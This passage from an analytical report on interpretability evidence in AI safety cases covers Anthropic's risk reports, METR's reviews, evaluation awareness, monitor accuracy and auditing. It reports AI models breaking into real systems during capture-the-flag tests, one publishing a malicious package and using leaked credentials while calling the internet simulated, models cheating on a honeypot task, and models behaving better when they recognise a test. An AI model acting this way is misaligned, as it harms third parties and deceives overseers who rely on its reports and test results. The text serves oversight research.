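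METR made no specific objection to the steering or the interpretability searches, but evidently did not think they settled the matter. It recommended that Anthropic investigate the presence and effects of evaluation awareness. Anthropic revised its report in March 2026, and in response METR withdrew two of its significant issues, neither of which concerned the third claim.

METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough to provide strong assurance. This mattered most for three of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic had considered: deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and manipulating government decisions. For each of these, Anthropic had relied on the assessment to conclude that the model had no tendency to attempt it, and had listed this as a strong reason for low concern.

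METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This experience after release partly made up for gaps in the pre-release evidence.

### The August 2026 risk report

By August, the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had grown to eight main claims. The third is that severe misalignment affecting a model across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment.

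The debate-based safety case described earlier needed all four of its claims to be true, whereas this argument can lose one line of evidence and be weakened rather than defeated. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% chance that a model has such a problem, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each of the four lines of evidence is independent and cuts the odds to a third. The odds fall to 1 to 324, or a chance of about 0.3%. If the reviewer then rejects the alignment assessment, the chance triples to about 0.9%, still far below the original 20%.

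The calculation fails if one problem weakens several lines of evidence at once. For example, the alignment assessment could be misleading if the model behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested. If its predecessors did the same, experience with them would be less reassuring too. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

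METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, so they could assess its reasoning but not repeat its measurements.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.) The company said it had become less certain after a series of incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Its explanation did not cite any discovery about the models' internal workings.

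### Investigating the cyber incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. Each was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the online library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet was simulated. Anthropic at first took these statements largely at face value. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed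 based only on what the model said.

Anthropic investigated whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation or had some awareness that it was attacking real systems. Its researchers read the model's written reasoning, asked it questions partway through the session, edited the transcript and reran the model, and read its internal activity.

The edited transcripts provided most of the causal evidence. Researchers added signs that the target was real at the point just before the model committed to uploading the package. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time with or without these signs. When researchers instead added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked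 for a simulated way to do so.

Researchers also inserted a reminder to stay within the scope of the exercise. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that this momentum helped bias the model's reading of the evidence.

The researchers used NLAs and the template lens, or T-lens, for the internal evidence. The T-lens measures how closely a piece of internal activity resembles the average activity before a particular word. The table includes results for a second model, an unreleased research model that had broken into other companies' systems during a similar exercise.

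| What the researchers looked for | How often they found it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| T-lens: words such as "perhaps" in sentences where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
| NLA: signs that the environment was real, during actions where Mythos 5 called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | – |
| NLA: signs of rationalising, in answers where Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | – |
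| NLA: signs of rationalising, in answers where the research model said it would not attack real targets but carried on | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped |

Anthropic called the evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own but weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal beliefs. That seems right, because the T-lens difference is small and the 19% figure has not been compared with the same measurement from a session in which the internet really was simulated. Anthropic also noted that the third row could have an innocent explanation. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the NLA output "building a justification for continuing" might only have described that text.

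Both tools read the model's activity without changing it, so these are not localization results. To get a localization result, researchers could have strengthened the representation that the NLA described as "real" and checked whether Mythos 5 stopped its attack. If it had stopped, that would have been evidence that the representation could influence the decision. They could also have suppressed the representation to see whether the model's occasional doubts disappeared.

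Even for diagnosis, the least demanding of the causal uses, Anthropic trusted written reasoning and follow-up answers more than the internal readings, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It also considered the edited transcripts less certain, since results from both internal readings and edited transcripts are sensitive to how researchers carry out the work. But the same investigation showed that an automated monitor reading the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

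The company also searched its training data and past models for the source of the biased reasoning. It found no single root cause, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the bias on a separate test. This kind of experiment identifies a part of training that affects a behaviour, not a component in the finished model.

Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, although it had seen milder signs. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model documented in April 2026, had used low-level access to running processes to search for users' credentials. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes further incidents beyond these four, from a separate evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. In that evaluation, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real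 people and organisations.

### The 43% score for Mythos 5.2

Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the misalignment risk at low and referred readers to the August report for the argument. The November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 included more striking internal evidence. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of the transcripts from the model's automated audit scored high for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

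An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means that the investigator found no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the signs were weak or unrelated to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more means that internal readings linked awareness to a concrete choice, and 43% of transcripts reached this level.

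The definition sounds causal because it requires the model to let its awareness "shape a substantive choice". But the procedure cheema describes relies on someone judging that the readings and the choice are connected, without suppressing the awareness to see whether the choice changes. In the terms Joshi and colleagues use, the procedure provides evidence of association, although the definition implies intervention.

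Cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure evaluation awareness, but says the system card's confusing wording and incomplete results make it hard to tell how common the awareness was. Cheema's more important criticism is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's guidance for Claude allows the model to notice tests but encourages it to behave the same way regardless. If the model did so, a score of 43% would be harmless.

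The missing estimate makes a large difference. Suppose the audit contains 1,000 transcripts, and the model misbehaves in 6 of them, all among the 570 where it shows little awareness. The measured rate is 0.6%.

- If awareness has no effect on behaviour, 0.6% is a fair estimate.
- If awareness prevents all misbehaviour, and the other 430 transcripts would otherwise have been like the 570, the true rate is 6 in 570, or about 1.1%.
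- If the 430 are the most tempting scenarios, and the model would have misbehaved in half of them had it not recognised a test, the true rate is 221 in 1,000, or about 22%.

The 43% figure is consistent with all three cases. Anthropic could help distinguish them by suppressing the awareness in those 430 transcripts and counting how often the model misbehaved, much as it did with Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier.

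An outside experiment gives some idea of the effect in Fable 5.2, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a honeypot task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53%.

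This result is causal, but it comes from changing the prompt and does not locate anything inside the model. It suggests that the newer model behaves better when it knows it is in a test, contrary to Anthropic's guidance. The experiment used one environment and took only a couple of days, and its author warned that the findings were very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested may also affect it differently from letting it work this out. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the ordinary runs, even 34% could be lower than the rate in real use.

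### Evidence from other developers

Other developers also use their models' internal activity, though not always to make causal claims. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini are monitors, which can work whether or not the activity they read causes anything. OpenAI's training guidelines call for experiments to find the root causes of incidents, but those experiments seem to concern training. Neither example shows a developer basing a release decision on the finding that a particular component causes a particular behaviour.

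### Has any localization result been load-bearing?

Judging by Anthropic's published arguments, developers have probably not relied on localization results in their safety cases so far. The clearest evidence is in the Opus 4.6 report, where Anthropic lists 13 load-bearing claims and gives examples of what would cast doubt on each. The claims cover matters such as security, monitoring, the pace of progress and the model's abilities, and none is about a feature, direction or circuit.

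One of the 13 does depend partly on internal evidence. It states that the methods used in the alignment audit appear sufficient to find dangerous goals in models no more capable than Opus 4.6. But the report also describes a lighter audit that might be enough for a new model fine-tuned from the same base by similar methods. This audit includes automated behavioural auditing, a review of the training data, and a test of whether the model can carry out a harmful side task unnoticed. It does not include interpretability, which suggests that the argument can do without it.

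It also helps to ask whether the conclusion would hold without the interpretability evidence. The pilot report reached almost the same verdict on Opus 4, "very low, but not completely negligible", without significant use of interpretability. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about Opus 4.6 while remaining uncertain about the claim that the interpretability work supported. Both comparisons are imperfect, because Opus 4 was a less capable model and METR could take several weeks of public use into account.

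The steering comparison comes closest to being essential to Anthropic's safety argument, because the company applied it to most of the evaluations that mattered for that argument. If Opus 4.6 had become much more dangerous when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, Anthropic could hardly have maintained that the model was unable to hide misaligned goals, and could have had a reason to delay or restrict it. Finding no such change was much weaker support for release, because the model might have recognised tests in a way the steering missed.

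## How strong should the evidence be for each use?

Most of Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 did not depend on its interpretability findings, so Anthropic did not have to decide how strong such findings must be before a release can rely on them. There is no agreed standard for this, but interpretability researchers have proposed ways of grading their claims, and safety engineering and medicine have older rules for acting on imperfect evidence.

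*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established* (2026) explains Michael Kane's theory of validity in educational testing. Under this theory, validity concerns the proposed interpretation and use of a test score, not the score itself, and more ambitious claims need more evidence. A reading test might be good enough for choosing a child's next book but not for deciding whether the child repeats a year. Likewise, we can judge how strong the evidence is from the experiment in which ablating F prevented 72 of 80 flawed programs only once the company says what it wants to do with the result.

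### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that interpretability could count as model evaluation, alongside benchmark scores, if its claims met three scientific standards. Repairing a known fault requires a falsifiable claim, meaning one that a targeted experiment could prove wrong. Finding a faulty mechanism behind outputs that look fine requires results that are reproducible across runs and inputs. Anticipating faults that nobody has seen requires claims that predict behaviour in new conditions.

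They rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. Probes come closest, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Sparse autoencoders get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction but fail on reproducibility, partly because the features they find depend on their training data. In one earlier study, a refusal feature found on chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text. The ratings are a summary judgement, not measurements, but they apply directly to F. The company should train several autoencoders with different data and random seeds, then check whether each contains a feature that fires on the same programs and whose ablation prevents the same flaws.

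A reproducible result can still support the wrong action, because two interpretations may fit the same data, as the rival labels for F did. Suppose a translation model was trained only on sentences in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes it choose the masculine Spanish article might represent "doctor" or "man", and the model is biased only if the neuron represents "doctor". Lee, Liu and colleagues therefore treat falsifiability and reproducibility as minimum conditions for acting on an interpretation, and use prediction to choose between interpretations that meet both.

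These standards would improve the company's claim but do not determine how much evidence is enough. The claim "F contributes to some hidden flaws in Python code" could be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive without supporting the claim "we took F out, so Y is gone".

### Five grades of claim

*Verdicts*, part of an online framework for judging mechanistic claims, grades the evidence instead. It has five tiers, and a claim must meet every requirement of one tier before moving to the next.

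| Tier | Main evidence required | Feature F |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined component, a falsifiable prediction and a measurement | Met |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation has a larger effect than ablating random components of the same size | Met, if random features prevent only a few of the 80 flaws |
| Mechanistically supported | The component also reproduces the behaviour with little help, affects other behaviours much less, and gives consistent results when the prompts, ablation method or random seed change | Not met: forcing F on produced flaws on only 5% of prompts |
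| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds on new sets of prompts or in another size of model | Not tested |
| Validated within scope | Researchers know what every part of the mechanism does and have tested where it stops applying | Not met |

Outside the scale, the framework calls a claim "underdetermined" if the evidence fits several mechanisms equally well, and "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts it. The weakest type of evidence sets the tier, so excellent ablation results cannot make up for an unreliable measurement. New evidence can also lower a grade. The framework places most published circuits in the second tier, and its main example of a fully validated mechanism comes from a toy transformer that does modular addition.

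Under this scheme, F is "causally suggestive" for Python web-server requests in one checkpoint. That grade fairly describes what the company knows about the mechanism, but it is a poor guide to what the company may do. F cannot reach the third tier because it is not sufficient for the flaws, yet neither monitoring nor removal requires sufficiency. A component could also reach the fourth tier while an unnoticed backup still produced the behaviour. A removal claim needs both a search for backups and a test on a representative sample of inputs, and the scheme requires neither below the fifth tier.

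Numerical scores have the same problem. Barez and colleagues propose scores for necessity, sufficiency and specificity, but acknowledge that any pass mark may lack a theoretical basis and will need calibration. Their specificity score divides a component's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. Suppose ablating F lowers the rate of flawed programs by 5.5 percentage points and shifts each control behaviour by 0.5 points. With two controls, the score is 5.5/6.5, or 0.85. With ten, it is 5.5/10.5, or 0.52, although F has not changed. A company could therefore make a fixed threshold easier to pass by choosing fewer controls.

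### Recording what would defeat the claim

Safety engineers have tried to separate whether an argument is sound from how much confidence it deserves. In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the developer first checks that the reasoning is complete and valid, then searches for defeaters, which are information that would cast doubt on part of it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a published argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

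A claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, up to the conclusion. The company therefore cannot outweigh one unanswered doubt with many good results elsewhere. For the claim that removing F removes the flaws, its register of defeaters might begin like this:

| Defeater | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Another component produces flaws when F is off | Joint ablation stops every flaw, and repeated searches and retraining reveal no other route |
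| The model uses a different route on other kinds of request | Clean results on a random sample of customers' requests, counted separately for each kind |
| Reviewers overlook subtle flaws | The same reviewers find nearly all the flaws that colleagues have planted |
| Ablation makes the model worse at programming | Working programs remain as common as before |
| The next checkpoint works differently | The same tests on that checkpoint |

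The team that wrote the argument is badly placed to complete this list, because it wants the argument to succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend searches by the team, then colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally outsiders. They mention an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. One participant said the reviewers found the risk partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

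Some doubts will remain, and the developer can put numbers on them. One method multiplies the probabilities of the separate claims, as with the four claims about the debate-trained system. A more cautious method adds up the doubts:

confidence in the conclusion ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about each claim)

Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that the company has disposed of each of the five defeaters. If these judgements are independent, the reviewer can be 0.95⁵, or 77%, sure that it has disposed of all five. Without assuming independence, adding up the five 5% doubts gives a confidence of at least 75%. To reach 95% overall, the reviewer would need to be about 99% sure of each. Barrett and colleagues found that, in a small fragment of the cyberattack argument, seven components each needed about 99.3% confidence to give 95% for the fragment. They doubt that developers can justify such figures, especially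 for judgements about future events.

They list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but the sum of doubts does not need it. The chance that at least one claim fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the claims are related. The cautious figure is therefore the better one for F, where the defeaters overlap. For example, a subtle flaw might both escape the reviewers and come from a component that the analysts missed. Both methods also penalise thoroughness, since each additional uncertain claim lowers the overall confidence, and a company that lists only two defeaters will appear more confident than one that lists five.

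To make the inputs less subjective, Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a language model estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters would hold, over several rounds. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%, and repeated runs gave similar answers. But copies of one model tend to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with different training.

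A developer can also gain confidence by claiming less. It could write "F fires on at least 96% of flawed programs like the ones we tested" instead of "Y cannot happen without F firing". Its 80 clean cases support the weaker claim at 95% confidence. That claim is more useful in a safety case, provided that the rest of the argument still holds if F misses up to 4% of such programs.

### When a stand-in misleads

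A closer parallel to monitoring F is medicine's surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. F could play the same role if the company retrained its model, saw that F no longer activated, and concluded that the flaws had stopped.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out the strictest test for a surrogate. The treatment must change both the surrogate and the outcome, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect. If Z is the treatment, here the retraining, the last condition is

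P(Y | F, Z) = P(Y | F)

For requests on which F does the same thing, the chance of a flaw should be the same before and after retraining. Suppose that before retraining, F fires on 80 of 1,000 requests, and the programs written for those 80 are the only flawed ones. After retraining, F fires on 8 of 1,000, a tenfold drop, but reviewers find 40 flawed programs, so the flaws have only halved. F was silent for 32 of those 40. F therefore fails the test, because the flaw rate when it is silent has risen from zero to 32 in 992, or about 3.2%.

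A surrogate misled American regulators in this way. Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. The Food and Drug Administration approved both drugs in the 1980s based on that effect. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later gave one of the drugs or a placebo to 1,498 survivors whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed in an initial test. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Although the extra beats predicted death and the drugs reduced them, the drugs also harmed the heart in another way.

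Regulators still accept surrogates, with conditions. For serious diseases, the FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but it generally requires the manufacturer to run further trials that measure the benefit itself. An AI developer could similarly limit a release while it collects evidence on whether F still tracks real flaws.

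The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because the company can set F directly and rerun the same request, whereas no doctor can treat a patient and then repeat the year without the drug. It is too optimistic in two others. Researchers running a trial eventually count deaths, but a developer worried about rare sabotage may never see the outcome that its surrogate is supposed to predict. Choosing checkpoints in which F shows little activity could also weaken the link between F and the flaws, whereas a patient's heart does not adapt to the test used to measure it.

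### Bradford Hill's considerations

In 1965 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for deciding whether an association, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. Together they make a causal claim more or less credible, and *Verdicts* points out that Hill did not intend them as a checklist. The framework's tiers are an attempt to formalise this combined judgement.

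F does well on several of these considerations. In the database incident, flaws were about 27 times as common with F intact, which is a strong effect. If different teams and prompts gave similar results, the finding would be consistent. If gradually raising F within its natural range gradually raised the rate of flaws, there would be a gradient. Other considerations need care. Plausibility, for example, counts for little when analysts wrote the feature's label after looking at the examples on which it fires.

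Temporality, the requirement that a cause come before its effect, is the one consideration epidemiologists cannot do without. In a transformer, a feature at layer 30 is always computed before the next token is written, so F meets this requirement almost automatically. The order of tokens is more informative. If F first fires after the model has written the flawed line, it cannot have caused that line and may be a reaction to the flaw.

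Hill was writing for situations in which researchers could not run the decisive experiment, such as assigning people to smoke for thirty years. The company can switch F off repeatedly, so a well-controlled ablation should outweigh Hill's other considerations. The larger mismatch is that epidemiologists wanted to know whether smoking causes lung cancer, not whether it is the only cause. Smoking satisfies all nine considerations, yet some people who never smoked get lung cancer. Similarly, F could satisfy all nine and the model could still write flawed code without it. Hill's considerations therefore suit a diagnosis much better than a claim about every route to Y.

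Hill's closing remarks, on when to act, apply better here. He thought slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, but very strong evidence would be needed to make people give up fuels, cigarettes or foods they liked. The threshold depended on what would happen if the judgement was wrong. By the same reasoning, a weak sign that F marks hidden flaws might justify delaying a release for a week but would be far too weak to justify releasing a model without other safeguards.

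### How much weight can internal evidence bear?

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability could ever support the most demanding of these decisions. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. He thought such scans would probably become a key part of testing the most capable models. He bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems within 5 to 10 years, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he opposed making the scans mandatory at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should require.

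Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once held similar hopes but argued against them in 2025. He did not expect interpretability, or any other current line of research, to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems, and he roughly defined "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Existing tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and researchers have no ground truth to measure their progress against. Above all, it is hard to prove that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, because analysts may have missed one. Nanda thought behavioural tests had equally serious problems, so he favoured combining several imperfect safeguards that fail in different ways.

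In July 2025, Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers need "a portfolio of different things" to be more confident that a system is safe. He praised probes as simple, boring and effective. In his introduction to the interview, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda now considered the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability probably dead.

A third view is that a modest reduction in risk is enough for internal evidence to count. The forum reply that put a good feature monitor's chance of catching a given attempt above 80% took this view. Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, likewise treat interpretability as one layer of defence among several. They say that partial understanding combined with strong behavioural safeguards may be acceptable for general AI services, but that high-stakes uses may need more.

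These positions are closer than they appear. Amodei also wrote that progress in interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", and a scan that detected most problems would fall far short of Nanda's 99.9%. Both could be right if interpretability became good at finding problems but never good enough to rule them out. Researchers can check a positive finding, for instance by ablating the suspected component, but a clean scan is harder to interpret because nobody can measure the detection rate for a kind of misalignment that nobody has seen. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how high the detection rate will get and how soon.

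Their later statements have moved towards practical work. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said his team had turned from reverse-engineering models to problems on which researchers can measure success. He cited the Claude Sonnet work on evaluation awareness, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. A month later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned that problems could arise during training and not appear in tests or small-scale use. In September 2026 he published an essay on pacing frontier development. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) describes the essay as a reversal of Amodei's earlier position on slowing down.

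Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3) that the team used to focus mainly on a complete account of how models work. It now gives more attention to research likely to affect safety work within about 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of bad behaviour. One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

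This trend makes internal evidence more important but no more accurate. If a monitor that reads the model's reasoning starts to miss more, the developer needs a better internal monitor to keep the same overall protection.

### How few misses are few enough?

The accuracy that a monitor needs depends on what else would stop the harm. Write t for the share of dangerous outputs that the company can tolerate getting past all its safeguards, o for the share that the other safeguards miss, and m for the share that the monitor on F misses. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past everything is m × o, so the monitor is good enough when

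m ≤ t/o

Suppose the company sets t at 0.1%. The last column uses the 3/n bound.

| Share missed by the other safeguards | Highest acceptable miss rate for the monitor | Dangerous outputs it must catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no other safeguards) | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 300 |
| 2% | 5% | 60 |

The 80 flawed programs on which F fired would be enough only in the last row. The severity of a failure determines t. If the company expects 100 attempts at serious sabotage over the model's lifetime and will accept a 1% chance that any of them succeeds, t is about 0.01%, and the monitor needs ten times as many clean cases in every row.

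Independence is a strong assumption, because a subtle flaw is hard for every safeguard to catch. Suppose 500 of 10,000 dangerous outputs are subtle. The monitor misses 100, all of them subtle. The other safeguards miss 1,000, including 450 of the subtle ones. These overall miss rates, 1% and 10%, satisfy the second row of the table. But the other safeguards miss 90% of subtle outputs, so about 90 of the monitor's 100 misses get past them as well. The combined failure rate is 0.9%, nine times what the company can tolerate.

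The relevant figure is the monitor's miss rate on outputs that the other safeguards have already missed, which in this example is 9% (90 in 1,000). To show that this rate is below 1%, the company needs a sample of 300 such outputs, all caught by the monitor. Since the other safeguards miss one dangerous output in ten, it has to collect about 3,000 dangerous outputs to get that sample. It would need as many with no other safeguards, so the whole saving in the second row came from assuming independence. A red team might find suitable cases faster by looking for outputs that get past the other safeguards, but these would not be a random sample.

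### Tests for each use

The table below applies these considerations to the five uses. F is the feature linked to hidden flaws, and E is the feature linked to recognising a test. "S" marks a test or risk from a source, and "I" marks an inference from the arguments in this and earlier sections.

| Use | Necessity | Sufficiency | Redundancy | Coverage | Replication | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
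| Monitoring | S: ablation stops Y in every one of a diverse, realistic set of model organisms | I: none | I: look for flaws while F is silent | I: enough dangerous outputs to show that m is below t/o, including ones that other safeguards miss | I: every new checkpoint | S: the monitor can fail without any sign |
| Removal | S: ablating F has a larger effect than ablating matched random features | I: none | S: look for backups that appear after the removal | I: enough clean results on each kind of request | I: a second team, and every new checkpoint | I: Y continues in a model described as repaired |
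| Diagnosis | S: on the incident, PN is above one half | I: none | I: none | S: the incident only | I: a second ablation method | I: the company repairs the wrong thing |
| Checking behavioural tests | I: suppressing E exposes a model trained to behave well only in tests | I: optional | I: look for other ways of recognising tests | S: the evaluations on which the safety case depends | S: steering vectors from several sources | I: test results look better than they should |
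| Corroboration | I: none | I: none | I: none | S: state how much of the model the search covered | S: blind searches of models with planted flaws | S: false confidence |

Only 11 of the 30 cells come from sources. The requirement for monitoring comes from the forum discussion of Grosse's sketch. *Verdicts* and Barez and colleagues both call for random controls, and Barez and colleagues also describe silent failures, backup pathways and false confidence. The threshold for diagnosis is one half, which courts have used. The narrow coverage for diagnosis follows from the limits that Joshi and colleagues place on counterfactual claims. The two sourced tests for evaluation awareness reflect what Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. The courts' threshold is the only pass mark in any of these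 sources.

Barez and colleagues suggest wording about coverage that developers could adopt immediately. A team that examined only the highest-scoring tenth of connections should report that it found no deception circuit among those connections, rather than that none exists. This wording shows readers how little the search may have covered.

The sufficiency column is nearly empty, although grading schemes tend to give sufficiency as much weight as necessity. For the five uses as stated, F's low PS does not weaken the company's safety case.

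In the example, F comfortably passes the test for diagnosis because PN for the database incident was at least 0.96. The company should still repeat the experiment with a second ablation method. As a monitor, F caught all 80 flawed programs. That result is enough for a tolerance of 0.1% only if the other safeguards miss no more than about 2.7% of flaws and fail independently. The removal claim fails because eight of the 80 programs were still flawed with F switched off.

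## How could auditors and regulators check such a claim?

Anyone outside the company has to take its results for feature F on trust. METR was in a similar position in August 2026, when its reviewers could assess Anthropic's reasoning but could not repeat its measurements. An auditor needs some form of access to the model to repeat such measurements, and few laws give anyone a right to that access.

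### What an outsider needs

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor should collect before testing anything, including the exact model version, the code, the prompts, the random seeds and the scoring method. For feature F, the auditor would also need the autoencoder that defines F, the average value that replaced it, the reviewers' verdicts on each program, and a record of everything the analysts tried. If they tested hundreds of features before settling on F, its good results on the original prompts could be partly due to luck.

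Much of this material is useful without any access to the weights.

| Material | What the auditor can check | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, programs and reviewers' verdicts | Whether the counts of 120 and 10 flawed programs are right | None |
| Code and logs | Whether the analysts did what they described | None |
| Record of failed attempts | How many features, settings and prompts the analysts tried | None |
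| The model behind an interface, with a switch for F | How often flaws appear on new prompts with F on and off | Inputs and outputs |
| Supervised white-box access | Controls, other kinds of ablation and backup routes | The auditor's code runs on the company's machines |
| A copy of the weights | All of the above, plus retraining, without the company's help | Full |

With only the first three, an auditor could catch miscounting and selective reporting but could not test F on new prompts. A switch for F would make such tests possible. The company could also supply unlabelled switches for other features, so that the auditor's reviewers don't know which one controls F. The auditor would still have to trust the company about what the switch does. A dishonest company could connect it to a filter that repairs flawed programs and has nothing to do with F.

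Supervised white-box access would close that gap. The auditor writes the code for each experiment, company staff check that it cannot copy the weights, and the auditor receives counts and summaries of internal activity. To confirm that the company has supplied the right model, the auditor can compute a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the weights file and compare it with one recorded at release. The auditor can also send the same prompts to the public service and check that the outputs match. Almost every test of F could run this way, without the theft risk of handing over a copy.

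Auditors who want to search for features independently normally have to train their own sparse autoencoder on the model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses less data by relating the model to a library of features that researchers build once and reuse. In tests on Mistral models with three planted objectives, this took about 53,000 tokens of text and 360 transcripts, compared with 400 million tokens for a new autoencoder. The best feature for the planted objective ranked first with this method and 12th on average with the new autoencoder. The advantage may be smaller for natural flaws, which do not stand out as planted ones often do.

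### An audit of feature F

The company first registers with the auditor its claim that F causes at least 80% of the hidden flaws that one named checkpoint of the model writes into Python web-server code. It also lists the results that would refute the claim, and then logs every departure from the plan. Mahale kept such a log for the study of 7,561 analyses, with the date of each change and whether anyone had already seen the affected result.

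The auditor first reruns the experiment on the original 2,000 requests. If the number of flawed programs does not fall from about 120 to about 10, the company has probably supplied the wrong checkpoint or incomplete code, and the two sides need to resolve this before continuing.

Next, the auditor draws 2,000 fresh requests from customers' traffic and does not show them to the company until the tests are over. Reviewers who don't know whether F was on or off judge the programs. The auditor mixes in some programs with planted flaws to measure how many the reviewers miss. The results might look like this:

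| Test | Result that would refute the claim | Auditor's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold F at its average on fresh requests | Flaws fall by less than 80% | 110 flawed programs become 18, a fall of 84% | Pass |
| Count each of five kinds of request separately | Flaws fall by less than 60% in any kind | File uploads: 14 become 10, a fall of 29% | Fail |
| Ablate 20 matched random features, one at a time | Any of them stops more than 20% of flaws | The most damaging stops 7 of 110 | Pass |
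| Count working programs | Their share falls by more than 1 percentage point | 94.0% becomes 93.6% | Pass |
| Repeat with 16 combinations of defensible settings | Fewer than 80% of them reach an 80% fall | 14 of 16 do | Pass |

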